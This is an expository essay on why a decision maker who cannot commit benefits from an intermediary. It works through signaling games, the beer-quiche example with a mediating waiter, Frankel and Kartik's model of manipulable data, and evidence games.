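# Why a decision maker who cannot commit gains from an intermediary

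## What the commitment problem is and how an intermediary eases it

A commitment problem arises when someone would gain by promising to act in a certain way but will not want to keep the promise when the time comes. Other people foresee this, so the promise changes nothing. One version affects anyone whose job is to judge others, such as a bank deciding whether to lend, a college deciding whom to admit, or an employer deciding whom to hire. The person being judged knows more about herself than the judge does, wants a favourable decision, and has some control over what the judge sees.

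The more weight a judge puts on a piece of evidence, the more the person supplying it gains by embellishing it, and the less the judge learns from it. He would do better if he could promise to react only mildly. But once he sees the evidence, he has every reason to make full use of it, and she knows that. A third party who sees the evidence and passes on only part of it can recover some or all of the benefit of such a promise, so the judge decides better even though he sees less.

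### Signals and the people who read them

Game theorists call the informed party the sender and the party who decides the receiver. The sender's type is her private information, such as whether she is strong or creditworthy. Sobel's encyclopedia article *Signaling Games* (2007) describes a signaling game as one in which the sender learns her type and takes an action the receiver can observe, and the receiver then takes an action that matters to both.

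The receiver begins with a prior, which is his estimate of how common each type is. When he sees a signal, he uses Bayes' rule to work out what share of the senders who would have sent it belongs to each type. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium everyone plays a best response, so nobody gains by changing their action alone. If the types send different signals in equilibrium, which economists call separation, the receiver learns each sender's type. If all types send the same signal, which they call pooling, he learns nothing.

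The theory began with a model of hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), in which an employer can see an applicant's education but not her productivity. One group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. Suppose the employer believes that anyone whose education reaches some threshold is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, the extra pay of 1 covers the cost of reaching it for the more productive group but not for the less productive group, so the employer's beliefs turn out to be correct. Spence called such beliefs self-confirming, since they lead to the behaviour that bears them out, and noted that mathematically they are a fixed point. Education separates the two groups in this example even though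 it makes no one more productive.

### Beer, quiche and a fight

Faking is often easy. The standard illustration is a game about a meal, devised by Cho and Kreps (*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, 1987). Whitmeyer (*Bayesian Elicitation*, 2019) used a version of it to show what an intermediary can do.

The sender is strong with probability 2/3 and a wimp with probability 1/3. She orders beer or quiche. Strong senders prefer beer, wimps prefer quiche, and either type gets 1 from ordering her favourite. The receiver then decides whether to fight her. Either type gets 2 from being left alone. The receiver gets 1 if he fights a wimp or leaves a strong sender alone, and 0 otherwise. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

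| Sender and order | Receiver fights | Receiver does not fight |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, beer | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Strong, quiche | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Wimp, beer | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Wimp, quiche | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

If the receiver sees the order himself, strong senders and wimps cannot always order different breakfasts in equilibrium. If strong senders ordered beer and wimps ordered quiche, he would fight only the quiche eaters. A wimp would then get 1 from quiche and 2 from beer, so she would order beer. If wimps ordered beer and strong senders ordered quiche, he would fight only the beer drinkers. A wimp would then get 0 from beer and 3 from quiche, so she would order quiche.

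Partial sorting is not an equilibrium either. Wimps split between beer and quiche only if they are indifferent, and in that case strong senders, who prefer beer, all order it. Every quiche order then comes from a wimp, so the receiver fights quiche eaters. At least two-thirds of beer drinkers are strong, so he leaves them alone, and the wimps are no longer indifferent because they all want beer. Strong senders would give up beer only if the receiver fought beer drinkers much more often than quiche eaters. But then every wimp would choose quiche, only strong senders would order beer, and the receiver would have no reason to fight beer drinkers.

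That leaves pooling, where everybody orders beer. Wimps put up with beer because the receiver would take a quiche order as a sign of weakness. His estimate stays at 2/3, and he fights nobody. He is right about all the strong senders and wrong about all the wimps, so his average score is 2/3, the same as he would get without seeing the orders.

In a second pooling equilibrium, everyone eats quiche. Theorists usually rule it out with the intuitive criterion, under which the receiver should not attribute an unexpected move to a type that could never gain by making it. A wimp already gets 3 in this equilibrium and cannot do better with beer, so the receiver should assume that anyone who drinks beer is strong and leave her alone. Strong senders would then switch to beer. The receiver's payoff is 2/3 in both equilibria.

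### The waiter

Now suppose a neutral waiter stands between the sender and the receiver. The waiter takes the order and tells the receiver either "fight" or "don't fight", following a rule that both players know beforehand. After a beer order, the waiter always reports "don't fight". After a quiche order, the waiter tosses a fair coin to choose between the two reports. The receiver never sees the order. The waiter does not know the sender's type and does not need to be able to detect it.

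The strong sender orders beer because it guarantees peace and a payoff of 3, while quiche gives her 2 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 1.

If the wimp orders quiche, she gets 3 or 1 with equal chance, an average of 2. If she orders beer, she avoids a fight but gets a drink she dislikes, which is also worth 2. She is indifferent, so ordering quiche is a best response. A designer who doesn't want to rely on a tie can have the waiter report "fight" after 49 per cent of quiche orders instead of 50. Quiche is then worth 2.02 to the wimp, and the receiver's average score falls from 0.833 to 0.830.

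Suppose the receiver faces 300 diners, 200 of them strong. The strong diners all order beer, which produces the report "don't fight". The 100 wimps order quiche, and the coin splits them into 50 reports of "fight" and 50 of "don't fight". When the receiver hears "fight", he knows the diner is a wimp, and he fights. When he hears "don't fight", the diner is one of 250 people, 200 of them strong. He therefore believes she is strong with probability 200/250, or 0.8, so leaving her alone scores 0.8 on average and fighting would score 0.2. Following the report is his best response in both cases, a requirement economists call the obedience condition. He makes the right choice for 250 of the 300 diners, a score of 5/6.

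Let q be the chance that a quiche order leads to the report "fight". Quiche is worth 3 − 2q to the wimp and beer is worth 2, so she orders quiche only if q is at most 1/2. The receiver scores 2/3 from the strong senders and q/3 from the wimps he catches, so he wants q to be as high as possible, which is 1/2. Reporting "fight" after some beer orders would make beer less tempting and let q rise further, but he would lose more from fighting strong senders than he gained from catching wimps. With strong senders at two-thirds of the population, the most that any such rule can give him is 5/6.

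A wimp loses 1 in enjoyment by choosing beer over quiche. If the receiver fights everyone who eats quiche and no one who drinks beer, choosing beer also lets her avoid a fight, which is worth 2 to her, so she gains by disguising herself. Spence's employer could prevent this by requiring more education, but this game has no drink that a wimp would enjoy even less than beer. The waiter instead reduces the gain from the disguise. When quiche leads to a fight only half the time, avoiding that risk is worth 1, so she no longer gains by drinking beer.

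Compared with the equilibrium in which everyone drinks beer, the change leaves no one worse off. Strong senders still get 3. Wimps still get 2 on average, because the benefit of eating what they like offsets the occasional fight.

The result also doesn't depend on the share of strong senders, μ, being 2/3. When μ is at least 1/2, the receiver's score under Whitmeyer's formulas is μ without the waiter and (1 + μ)/2 with him. The gain is largest when the two types are equally common, and the score then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. When most senders are wimps, the best rule changes. The waiter reports "fight" after every quiche order and after half the beer orders, which raises the receiver's score from 1 − μ to 1 − μ/2.

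### Why the receiver cannot just promise

The receiver could do without the waiter only if senders believed him. He would watch the orders himself and announce that he will toss a coin whenever somebody asks for quiche. Strong senders would then drink beer, wimps would eat quiche, and he would score 5/6, as he does with the waiter.

Once a quiche order arrives, however, the receiver has no reason to keep his promise. Only wimps order quiche, so he is certain that he faces one. Fighting scores 1, and tossing the coin scores 1/2 on average. Keeping the promise can no longer affect the order, so he fights. Fighting every quiche eater is ex-post optimal, meaning best for him once the sender has acted and the evidence is in. Wimps foresee this and order beer, so the order no longer reveals who is a wimp, and the receiver is back at 2/3. Without commitment, he is limited to fixed points, which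 are rules that are still best for him given the behaviour they provoke, and in this game each of them gives him 2/3.

With the waiter in place, the receiver does not face this temptation. He knows that 50 of the 250 diners for whom the waiter reports "don't fight" are wimps, and he would fight those 50 if he could, but he cannot tell which ones they are.

The receiver is also tempted to look at the kitchen ticket. On any one evening he would gain by looking, because with senders ordering as the waiter's rule leads them to, he could sort all 300 correctly. But if senders came to expect it, they would all order beer. The arrangement therefore still depends on a promise, in this case about what the receiver will find out. The case for an intermediary is that this promise is easier to keep than one about how he will act, because the order never reaches his table.

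### When more information hurts

A decision maker acting alone cannot lose by learning more. He can always ignore the new fact and do what he would have done without it, so his best plan with the fact is at least as good as his best plan without it.

More information helps the receiver as long as the diners order from habit. Suppose strong people always drink beer and wimps always eat quiche, whoever is watching. A receiver who sees the orders is then right about all 300 diners. One who hears only the waiter's report is right about 250, and one who learns nothing is right about 200.

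The ranking changes if the diners care about what the receiver will do. The waiter's report still gets him 250, and seeing nothing still gets him 200. Seeing the orders now also gets him 200, because the diners order differently. The argument about the lone decision maker took the evidence as given, but here the diners choose their orders with his response in mind, so the evidence depends on what he can see.

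Like watching the sender's own conduct, learning about the sender beforehand from an outside source can leave the receiver worse off. Whitmeyer constructs an example with four types of sender and two possible decisions. At one prior, the best equilibrium gives the receiver about 0.82. If outside news moves the receiver's estimate of the sender's type slightly in one direction, the best equilibrium gives only 0.69, because the receiver becomes too sure which decision is right and the sender no longer reveals anything useful. News that might move the estimate either way therefore lowers the receiver's average payoff, and a receiver with no intermediary would turn it down even if it were free.

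In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) describes the same problem for decisions that vary by degree, such as how much to lend. To discourage manipulation, the receiver makes his decision less sensitive to a feature that the sender can alter with effort, such as a test result. She then manipulates it less, which makes it a better guide to her quality. The receiver therefore wants to make his decision more sensitive to the feature again, and he cannot keep to the lower sensitivity that would have served him best.

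### Three degrees of commitment

Ball compares three regimes that differ in how much the receiver, or someone acting for him, can fix in advance.

| Regime | What is fixed in advance | What the receiver sees | His score at the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaling (no commitment) | Nothing | The order | 2/3 |
| Scoring (commitment to information) | How reports depend on orders | The report only | 5/6 |
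| Screening (commitment to decisions) | What he will do after each order | The order | 5/6 |

If players settle on the receiver's best equilibrium, moving down the table never hurts him. An intermediary can pass on everything, which reproduces signaling. A receiver who can commit to his decisions can commit to whatever he would have done after hearing the intermediary's report. Formally, Whitmeyer describes screening as the scoring problem without the obedience condition, so that orders replace recommendations.

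Either step may or may not bring a gain. In the meal example, a binding rule adds nothing to the gain from committing to information, and Whitmeyer proves that this holds whenever the receiver has only two possible decisions. Even a binding rule falls short of a perfect score of 1, because it removes the receiver's temptation to overreact but does not change what wimps want. If the rule were to fight every quiche eater, wimps would still choose beer.

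A decision maker can sometimes commit to what information it will receive without a third party. A university writes its own application form, and Whitmeyer points out that the form can ask for an exact test score, a broad band or no score at all. In other cases a separate party withholds information. Whitmeyer suggests staffing agencies, which can improve hiring even if they have no special skill at judging talent, and consultants who advise a firm on whether to enter a market where the incumbent's prices are a kind of signal.

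### Where the idea comes from

In Spence's model, sending a signal lowers the sender's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) gives the basic model of the other branch of the theory, in which messages have no direct effect on payoffs. A better-informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's sends a message, and the receiver acts on it. In equilibrium the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies, because the receiver would not believe an exact report.

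An outsider can improve on what the sender and receiver manage by themselves. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) credits Roger Myerson with the observation that an unreliable channel can help. In 1991 he described a sender and receiver for whom direct messages are useless but who can communicate by a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. His *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems* (1987) had already presented a game, which he attributed to Joseph Farrell, where no substantive communication is possible without some noise.

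Both are special cases of a mediator. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes a scheme in which each person reports privately to a trustworthy mediator, who then recommends an action to each. The plan works if it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly and follow the recommendations. Myerson's revelation principle holds that such a mediator can achieve anything that people can achieve in equilibrium under any institution, so a designer only needs to consider plans of this kind. Françoise Forges developed the theory of such communication devices in the same years. Forges (1990), in *Equilibria with Communication in a Job Market Example*, studied an applicant and an employer who has to decide whether to hire her and for which position, and found that a device makes possible outcomes that the two could not reach by conversation, however long.

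*Mediation in Situations of Conflict and Limited Commitment* (Mitusch and Strausz, 2004) explains why a mediator should matter only when commitment is missing. A receiver who can bind himself has no use for a mediator, because he can promise to do whatever the mediator would have done. A receiver who cannot bind himself often does better with partial information than with full information, so somebody has to blur the information he gets. If the sender does this by choosing at random between messages, she must be indifferent between the results. A mediator removes that requirement, because the sender has only to accept the gamble as a whole. The wimp who has ordered quiche, for example, gets 3 from one side of the waiter's coin and 1 from the other, and if she could choose the report herself she would choose "don't fight" every time.

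The mediators in this tradition receive costless reports. Ball's intermediary, like Whitmeyer's waiter, observes costly actions, and in the meal example the receiver gains only because the actions are costly. If neither type cared what she ate, both would want only to avoid a fight and would order whichever dish led to fewer fights. No rule the waiter could adopt would then raise the receiver's payoff above 2/3. If getting the favourite dish is worth c to the sender, with c no more than 2, the waiter can report "fight" after a share c/2 of quiche orders, and the receiver gets 2/3 + c/6. The waiter's rule relies on an existing difference in tastes between the types, and the receiver learns more when that difference is larger.

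## Checking whether the missing commitment costs anything

An intermediary can help only if the receiver loses something by being unable to commit. To check, a designer calculates the receiver's payoff twice, once assuming he can commit to any rule he announces and once assuming he always does what the evidence warrants. The difference is the most an intermediary can recover.

In the meal example, the gap between 5/6 and 2/3 was one decision in six. Many decisions vary by degree, such as the size of a loan or a website's rank in search results. For these, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) gives a model that a designer can solve by hand.

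### One feature that senders can push up

Each sender has a quality η, which the receiver wants to know, and a distortion ability γ, which he does not care about. He sees one feature x, such as a test score, and makes the decision y = βx + β₀, where β is the weight he puts on the feature and the constant β₀ corrects for the average amount of distortion.

The sender wants y to be high. Moving the feature away from its natural level η costs her (x − η)²/(2mγ), where m is the same for everyone and measures how easy the feature is to manipulate. One more unit of x raises the decision by β and costs (x − η)/(mγ), so she stops where these are equal:

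x = η + mβγ

Her distortion is mβγ. It is zero when the receiver ignores the feature, and it grows in proportion to the weight he gives it.

The receiver wants to minimize the accuracy loss, the average squared gap between y and η. Frankel and Kartik split this loss into two parts. The first arises because a high x may come from high quality or from a talent for distortion, and the receiver can't tell which even if he uses x as well as possible. The second arises when the receiver gives the data more or less weight than they warrant. A receiver who cannot commit never incurs the second part, because he moves to the warranted weight once he sees the data.

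Suppose that quality and distortion ability are uncorrelated, and write ση and σγ for their standard deviations. If the receiver sets β₀ correctly, the accuracy loss is

ση²(1 − β)² + m²σγ²β⁴

The first term arises because a weight below 1 passes on only part of the differences in quality. The weight enters the second term twice because it both leads senders to distort and carries the distortion into the decision. The weight the data warrant is the slope from a regression of quality on the feature, which is ση²/(ση² + m²β²σγ²).

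When m and both standard deviations equal 1, the loss is (1 − β)² + β⁴ and the warranted weight is 1/(1 + β²).

A naive receiver estimates his rule from data he collected before anything depended on the feature. In those data x equals η, so he chooses a weight of 1. Once senders know the rule, they distort the feature, and his loss is 1, the same as if he had ignored the feature and treated everyone as average.

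The fixed point solves β = 1/(1 + β²), or β³ + β = 1, which gives a weight of 0.682 and a loss of 0.318.

A receiver who can commit chooses the weight β that minimizes his loss, given how senders respond to it. The minimum is where 2β³ + β = 1, which gives a weight of 0.590 and a loss of 0.289. The best weight for the data senders then produce is 0.742, so he would like to raise the weight once he has the data. If he could do so once, by surprise, his loss would fall to 0.258. If senders expected the change, they would distort more, and he would end up at the fixed point.

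| Rule | Weight | Loss from blurred data | Loss from misused data | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive rule | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fixed point | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Best binding rule | 0.590 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

### Why the best rule is flatter than the fixed point

If the receiver lowers the weight by 0.01 from the fixed point, senders distort a little less, and the loss from blurred data falls by 0.0064. But he now gives the data slightly too little weight, which adds a loss of 0.0004. If he lowers the weight by 0.02, the gain doubles to about 0.0128, while the added loss roughly quadruples to 0.0015.

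The loss from lowering the weight starts small because the receiver uses the data optimally at the fixed point, where a small change in either direction adds almost no error. The blurring is not at its lowest there, so a small reduction in the weight reduces it at a steady rate. In economists' terms, the gain is first-order and the loss is second-order. Each further reduction adds more error than the last, and at a weight of 0.590 the loss from another small reduction would equal the gain.

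The result does not depend on these numbers. Frankel and Kartik prove that, for any imperfect correlation between quality and distortion ability, the best binding weight is positive and smaller than every positive fixed point. Their proof compares only linear rules. In slides with the same title, Frankel and Kartik (2020) say that nonlinear rules can typically do better, but that linear ones are easier to verify and commit to. The gap in the table may therefore understate the value of full commitment.

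### How much a promise is worth

The weights in this model depend only on the correlation ρ between quality and distortion ability and on the ratio k = mσγ/ση. This ratio is how much senders would differ in distortion if the weight were 1, divided by how much they differ in quality, which is what the receiver wants to know. It rises with the stakes and with unequal access to ways of manipulating the feature, and it falls when senders differ more in quality.

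With zero correlation, the fixed point solves k²β³ + β = 1 and the best binding rule solves 2k²β³ + β = 1. The losses below are shares of the loss from ignoring the feature.

| k | Weight at the fixed point | Best binding weight | Loss at the fixed point | Loss under the binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.152 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.590 | 0.318 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.418 | 0.500 | 0.461 |
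| 10 | 0.200 | 0.161 | 0.800 | 0.771 |

The promise helps little here, cutting the loss by at most about 9 per cent. The reduction is largest when k is near 1, because there is hardly any distortion to discourage when k is small, and the feature is nearly useless under any rule when k is large.

The correlation can greatly change how much commitment reduces the loss. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation in school testing, since the same family resources pay for good schooling and test preparation. They think a negative correlation is plausible for online sellers, because a seller who pays for fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. With k = 1 and a correlation of −0.5, the loss is 0.529 at the fixed point and 0.430 under the best binding rule, so commitment reduces the loss by almost a fifth.

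Without commitment, the decision maker can lose nearly all the benefit of using the feature. Suppose the worst senders are the best at distorting, with a correlation close to −1, and k is just above 1/4. Distortion then raises the features of bad senders most. At a moderate weight, this squeezes the features together without changing their order, and a weight of about 2 corrects for the squeeze almost exactly. But the best weight for the data produced under that weight is slightly higher. Each increase squeezes the features further and raises the best weight again, until good and bad senders look nearly alike. The resulting fixed point is barely more accurate than ignoring the feature, while committing to a weight of about 2 is almost perfectly accurate.

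A designer can estimate k from the spread of the feature before and after it began to count. With zero correlation the variance of x is ση²(1 + k²β²). If the receiver puts a weight of 0.5 on a feature and its variance then rises by a quarter, k²β² is 0.25 and k is 1. When the correlation may not be zero, the variance is ση²(1 + 2ρkβ + k²β²), and the designer needs to observe the feature under two different positive weights to find both numbers. The fixed point then solves

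k²β³ + 2ρkβ² + (1 − ρk)β = 1

and the best binding weight solves

2k²β³ + ρkβ(3β − 2) + β = 1

If this second equation has more than one positive solution, the smallest is the right one.

The comparison also assumes that the receiver wants to know only η. A college might also value γ, a knack for preparing for tests, because it will help the student later. More weight on the score makes it a better guide to γ, so a receiver who cares enough about γ should commit to a weight above the fixed point. With m = 1 and zero correlation, this happens when γ makes up more than about 38 per cent of the mix he is trying to match. A receiver who benefits directly from a higher x, such as a firm that sells what its employees produce while it assesses them, also has a reason to raise the weight. A receiver who counts the senders' costs as his own has a reason to lower it further.

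### Retraining and competition lead to the fixed point

A receiver can reach the fixed point without solving an equation, by repeatedly re-estimating his rule from new data. Suppose k is 1 and he starts with the naive weight of 1. After senders adapt, he collects new data and estimates a weight of 0.5. Senders then have less to gain from distorting and do less of it, so his next estimate is 0.8. The estimates after that are 0.61, 0.73, 0.65 and 0.70, and they converge to 0.682. At 0.61 he is close to the best binding rule, with a loss of 0.291, but he moves away from it when he re-estimates the weight from the new data.

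With zero correlation, updating converges if k is 2 or less, but if k is 3, the weight ends up jumping between 0.13 and 0.87. When the weight is 0.87, the loss is more than five times what it would be if the receiver ignored the feature.

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under two names. In strategic classification, a designer publishes a classifier and people then alter their features, at a cost, to get the label they want. Frankel and Kartik cite work on it by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters from 2016, among others. Performative prediction is a broader term for cases in which acting on a prediction changes the data. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged, and optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it produces. In the example above, the stable weight is 0.682 and the optimal weight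 is 0.590. A designer who publishes a classifier and leaves it alone can use the optimal weight, but a firm that retrains every month can do so only if it commits not to use what it learns.

Competition can have the same effect as retraining. A bank that gave credit data less weight than they warrant would lose out to banks that gave them full weight, so Frankel and Kartik expect a market with many banks to end up at the fixed point. They draw the same conclusion for colleges that use test scores, and suggest that admissions become less accurate as colleges compete harder. A single college could not fix this by giving scores less weight.

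### When distortion does no harm to accuracy

In Spence's hiring model the employer learns who is productive, so no promise could make him more accurate. This depends on a condition called single crossing, which means that each further increase in the signal is easier for a better sender than for a worse one. Frankel and Kartik's senders don't satisfy it, because they differ in two ways and the receiver sees only one number. A weak student with an excellent tutor may find it easier to raise her score than a good student with no tutor.

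Single crossing is not enough if the feature has a ceiling, because once the best students all reach the top mark, other students can join them there and the receiver can no longer tell them apart. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple model that flattening the rule also helps when a ceiling causes the information loss.

The cost of separating is pure waste in Spence's example. A receiver who cares about that waste may still want to commit, although committing won't make his decisions more accurate.

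Distortion also doesn't reduce accuracy if everyone distorts by the same amount. If all senders have γ equal to 1, every feature rises by mβ. The receiver subtracts mβ and recovers each sender's quality exactly, with a weight of 1. Test preparation reduces accuracy only when students have unequal access to it or use it unequally.

Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives a more general test for cases in which senders choose among a finite number of actions. Commitment has no value if a slight change to the best binding rule, in any direction, changes the receiver's payoff only slightly once senders respond. The best binding rule at the meal, a fight after half of the quiche orders, fails this test because at 51 per cent every wimp switches to beer and the receiver's score drops from 0.83 to 0.67.

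A jump like this means only that commitment may have value. Hancart proves that commitment has no value without a jump, but not that it always has value with one. The test also doesn't apply to senders who can distort by any amount. In the one-feature model, the loss changes smoothly with the weight, yet commitment still helps.

### Evidence that senders can hide but not forge

The senders so far have been able to make themselves look better than they are, but some evidence does not allow this. A job applicant can leave a rejection letter out of her file, but she can't turn it into an acceptance. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) shows that under fairly natural conditions, a receiver who faces this kind of evidence gains nothing from a binding rule.

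In one of their examples, a professor negotiates her salary with a dean, who wants to pay what she is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence about their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have positive evidence and are worth 90. The remaining quarter have negative evidence and are worth 30. Each can show her evidence or claim to have none.

Suppose the dean makes no promises. A professor with positive evidence shows it and gets 90. One with negative evidence hides it. The dean knows this, so when he sees no evidence he pays the average value of the two groups who show none:

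(0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50

He underpays the professors who truly have no evidence by 10 and overpays those with negative evidence by 20. His accuracy loss is 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 400 = 150. If he had paid everyone 60, his loss would have been 450.

If the dean can commit, he can promise to pay the professor for showing negative evidence. She will show it only if she gets at least as much as she would for showing nothing. Suppose he promises 51 for negative evidence and 50 for none. She now shows it, and he pays 51 to someone he knows is worth 30, which raises his loss to 160. But he wanted the evidence so that he could pay her less. The best he can do is pay the same amount in both cases, and the best such amount is 50, which he would have paid without commitment.

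In the one-feature model, the receiver's promise made senders distort less, so he saw clearer data. The dean would not get this benefit from making a promise.

Earlier results covered a listener who must accept or reject a request. Glazer and Rubinstein studied a speaker who makes a claim about two facts and a listener who can check only one of them in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004). In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), they let the speaker choose what to show and proved that every rule that is best for the listener in advance is also ex-post optimal.

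In one example, a speaker wants to convince a listener that her average rank in two tasks is in the upper half, but she can show him only one of the results. Her ranks are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the listener accepts any rank above 1/2, he makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. The best rule is to accept only a rank of at least 2/3, which reduces this to a sixth of the time.

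The listener doesn't need to commit to the stricter standard, because he has no wish to relax it. A speaker who can show a rank of 2/3 or more deserves acceptance four times out of five, but one who can't deserves it only one time in eight, so the listener prefers to reject her.

With more than two possible decisions, the result also needs a form of concavity, which Sher (2011) identifies in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*. Roughly, a listener who has to please the speaker to a given degree must prefer doing so with a moderate decision for certain over a gamble between extreme ones. A listener who minimises squared error satisfies this condition.

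*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to several competing senders. Suppose a dean has one post to fill and several departments want it. Each may or may not be able to prove how good its candidate is. For each department, the dean works out what value to assume if it proves nothing, as he did with the figure of 50 above. The department with the highest assumed value gets the post unless another department proves a higher value, in which case the post goes to the department that proves the highest value. The dean would choose this way even if he had promised nothing.

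Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to remain silent. In the United States, judges and juries may not hold a defendant's silence against her. Hart and colleagues argue that courts should allow the natural conclusion from silence, because drawing it is already the most accurate policy in their model. The argument depends on assuming that accuracy is the court's only aim and that an innocent person who has evidence can safely present it.

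### Cases that break the conditions

The results on evidence no longer hold if senders can forge it at a cost. The one-feature model fits bought reviews and doctored accounts, even when senders present them as documents.

They can also fail when senders want different things. Hart and colleagues change the dean's problem so that half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, while the other half have negative evidence, are worth 30 and want a salary as close as possible to 50, perhaps because a higher one brings unwelcome duties. Without a binding rule, nobody shows evidence, everyone gets 45, and the accuracy loss is 225. With one, the dean pays 30 for negative evidence and 70 for none. Professors with negative evidence are 20 away from their ideal either way, so they are willing to show it, and the loss falls to 50. The rule has to be binding because once the dean knows that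 a professor has no evidence, he would rather pay her 60, and if professors with negative evidence expected that, they would hide it again.

The same difficulty arises when a firm hires for different kinds of jobs. Vohra, Espinosa and Ray (2021), in *A Principal-Agent Relationship with No Advantage to Commitment*, describe a firm with a specialist post and a generalist post. The firm wants to hire only specialists, but a generalist does less harm in the generalist post and prefers it. If the firm could promise her that post, she would admit to being a generalist. Without the promise, she expects to be turned away if she admits it, so she claims to be a specialist. With equal numbers of both types and a harm of 1 from a generalist in the specialist post, the firm's average payoff is 0.5 without the promise and 0.75 with it. The firm can get 0.875 by instead promising her an even chance of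 the generalist post or no job.

Ben-Porath and colleagues allow some senders to want exactly the opposite of what others want, as long as they don't differ in any other way. Hancart shows that this condition can't be relaxed much. In his example, all senders rank three decisions in the same order but differ in how much they dislike gambles, and this is enough to make commitment valuable.

Time limits cause a milder problem. Suppose that senders worth 0, 1 and 3 are equally common, and that the best sender has both the worst sender's document and the middle sender's but has time to show only one. If she shows the middle sender's document, the receiver pays 2 for it and 0 for the other, and his loss is 0.67. If she shows the worst sender's document, he pays 1.5 for it and 1 for the other, and his loss is 1.5. Both are equilibria. The receiver could get the better one by announcing what he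 will pay, and he would have no reason to go back on it if senders believed him. He therefore needs a way to coordinate expectations, which is easier to get than the power to bind himself.

Even when senders can show everything, play may settle on a bad equilibrium. Hart and colleagues alter the salary example so that a few professors have both positive and negative evidence. There is then an equilibrium in which nobody shows anything, because the dean would take positive evidence as a sign that the professor was hiding something bad. The dean's loss is 594, compared with 294 in the better equilibrium. To rule this out, they assume that people tell the whole truth when they have nothing to gain by hiding part of it, and that the dean takes unexpected evidence at face value. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome in all but exceptional evidence games by considering only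 equilibria in which no group of senders could gain by jointly changing what they disclose.

### A short checklist

1. **Can senders fake the evidence, or only withhold it?** If they can only withhold it, can show all they have and all want the same decision, the receiver gains nothing from a binding rule or an intermediary. The designer should check that senders expect the receiver to take good evidence at face value.
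2. **If they can fake it, do they differ in how easily they do so?** If everyone distorts equally, the receiver can subtract the distortion.
3. **Does each step up always cost a better sender less, with no ceiling on the feature?** If so, he learns every sender's quality. A promise could then save senders some expense but would not make him more accurate.
4. **How large are k and the correlation?** The designer can estimate them from the spread of the feature under different weights, then solve for the fixed point and the best binding rule. With zero correlation the most to expect is a cut of about 9 per cent in the loss. The cut can be much larger if the worst senders are the best at distorting.
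5. **Does the receiver want anything besides accuracy?** If he values the effort or the skill that goes into distortion, the best rule may be steeper than the fixed point. An arrangement designed to flatten his response would then make things worse.
6. **What would he do if he were free to choose again after seeing the evidence?** If he would stay with the best binding rule, nothing is lost by his inability to commit. If he would change it, the designer should compare the gap with what an intermediary would cost.

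## Deciding what to withhold: recommendations the receiver will follow

If the lack of commitment leads to worse outcomes, a designer has to choose what the intermediary will pass on. The options include exact scores, bands, grades and deliberate random errors, but the designer can limit the search to recommendations, because an intermediary never needs to tell the receiver more than which decision to take.

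### The designer's problem

Suppose a credit bureau gives each applicant a grade from A to E, and a bank lends to anyone with an A or a B. The bureau could just as well report "lend" for both grades and "refuse" for the others. Lending is the bank's best response to an A and to a B, so it is also the best response when the bank can't tell which of the two grades the applicant got. Applicants care only about whether they get the loan, so they behave as before. If the bank used to toss a coin to decide on applicants with a C, the bureau can toss the coin instead and report "lend" or "refuse" accordingly.

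If an intermediary can bring about an outcome with some set of reports, it can also do so by recommending decisions that the receiver is willing to follow. This is Myerson's revelation principle applied to intermediaries, and Whitmeyer proves it for signaling games in general.

To write the problem down, let μ(θ) be the share of senders of type θ. A sender of that type chooses message m with probability σ(m|θ), and the intermediary responds to m by recommending decision a with probability π(a|m). Her payoff uS(a, m, θ) depends on the decision, on her type and on what the message cost her. The receiver's payoff uR(a, θ) depends only on the decision and her type. The designer chooses π and σ to maximize the receiver's average payoff,

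Σθ μ(θ) Σm σ(m|θ) Σa π(a|m) uR(a, θ)

under two conditions. The sender's incentive condition requires that no type gains by switching from a message m that she uses to another message m′:

Σa π(a|m) uS(a, m, θ) ≥ Σa π(a|m′) uS(a, m′, θ)

The obedience condition becomes, for every recommended decision a and every alternative a′:

Σθ μ(θ) Σm σ(m|θ) π(a|m) [uR(a, θ) − uR(a′, θ)] ≥ 0

Without the obedience condition, the problem is to find the best binding rule, which is much easier. Whitmeyer shows that the designer can assume each type always sends the same message, and that for any assignment of messages to types, the best π solves a linear program. The designer can therefore solve the binding-rule problem first and then check whether the receiver would follow each order if it were only a recommendation. If he would, the designer has also found the best intermediary.

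The principle simplifies what the receiver hears, but it doesn't determine what the sender does. When messages are free, the designer can ask senders to report their types truthfully. When messages are costly, the best arrangement may require a type to mix between messages or even fake one.

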